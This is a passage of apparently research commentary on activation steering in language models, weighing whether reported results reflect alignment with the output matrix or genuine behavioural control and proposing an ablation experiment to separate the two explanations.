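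Billa's results are good evidence about where a vector aligns with the output matrix, which is useful for making a particular token more likely. They are weaker evidence about control of behaviour, since the main outcome is the probability of a single token and the redirected completions are short facts. Steering can also be effective before the late layers. Tan and colleagues got their best results for Llama 2 at 41% of depth, and Billa steered refusal in Llama 3.2 1B from the middle layer. In those cases, later layers may turn the added vector into a different output.

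Researchers could help separate the two explanations by removing the part of the steering vector that lies along the target's unembedding vector, then letting the model write freely. If the replies still changed as intended, direct alignment with the output matrix couldn't be the whole explanation.
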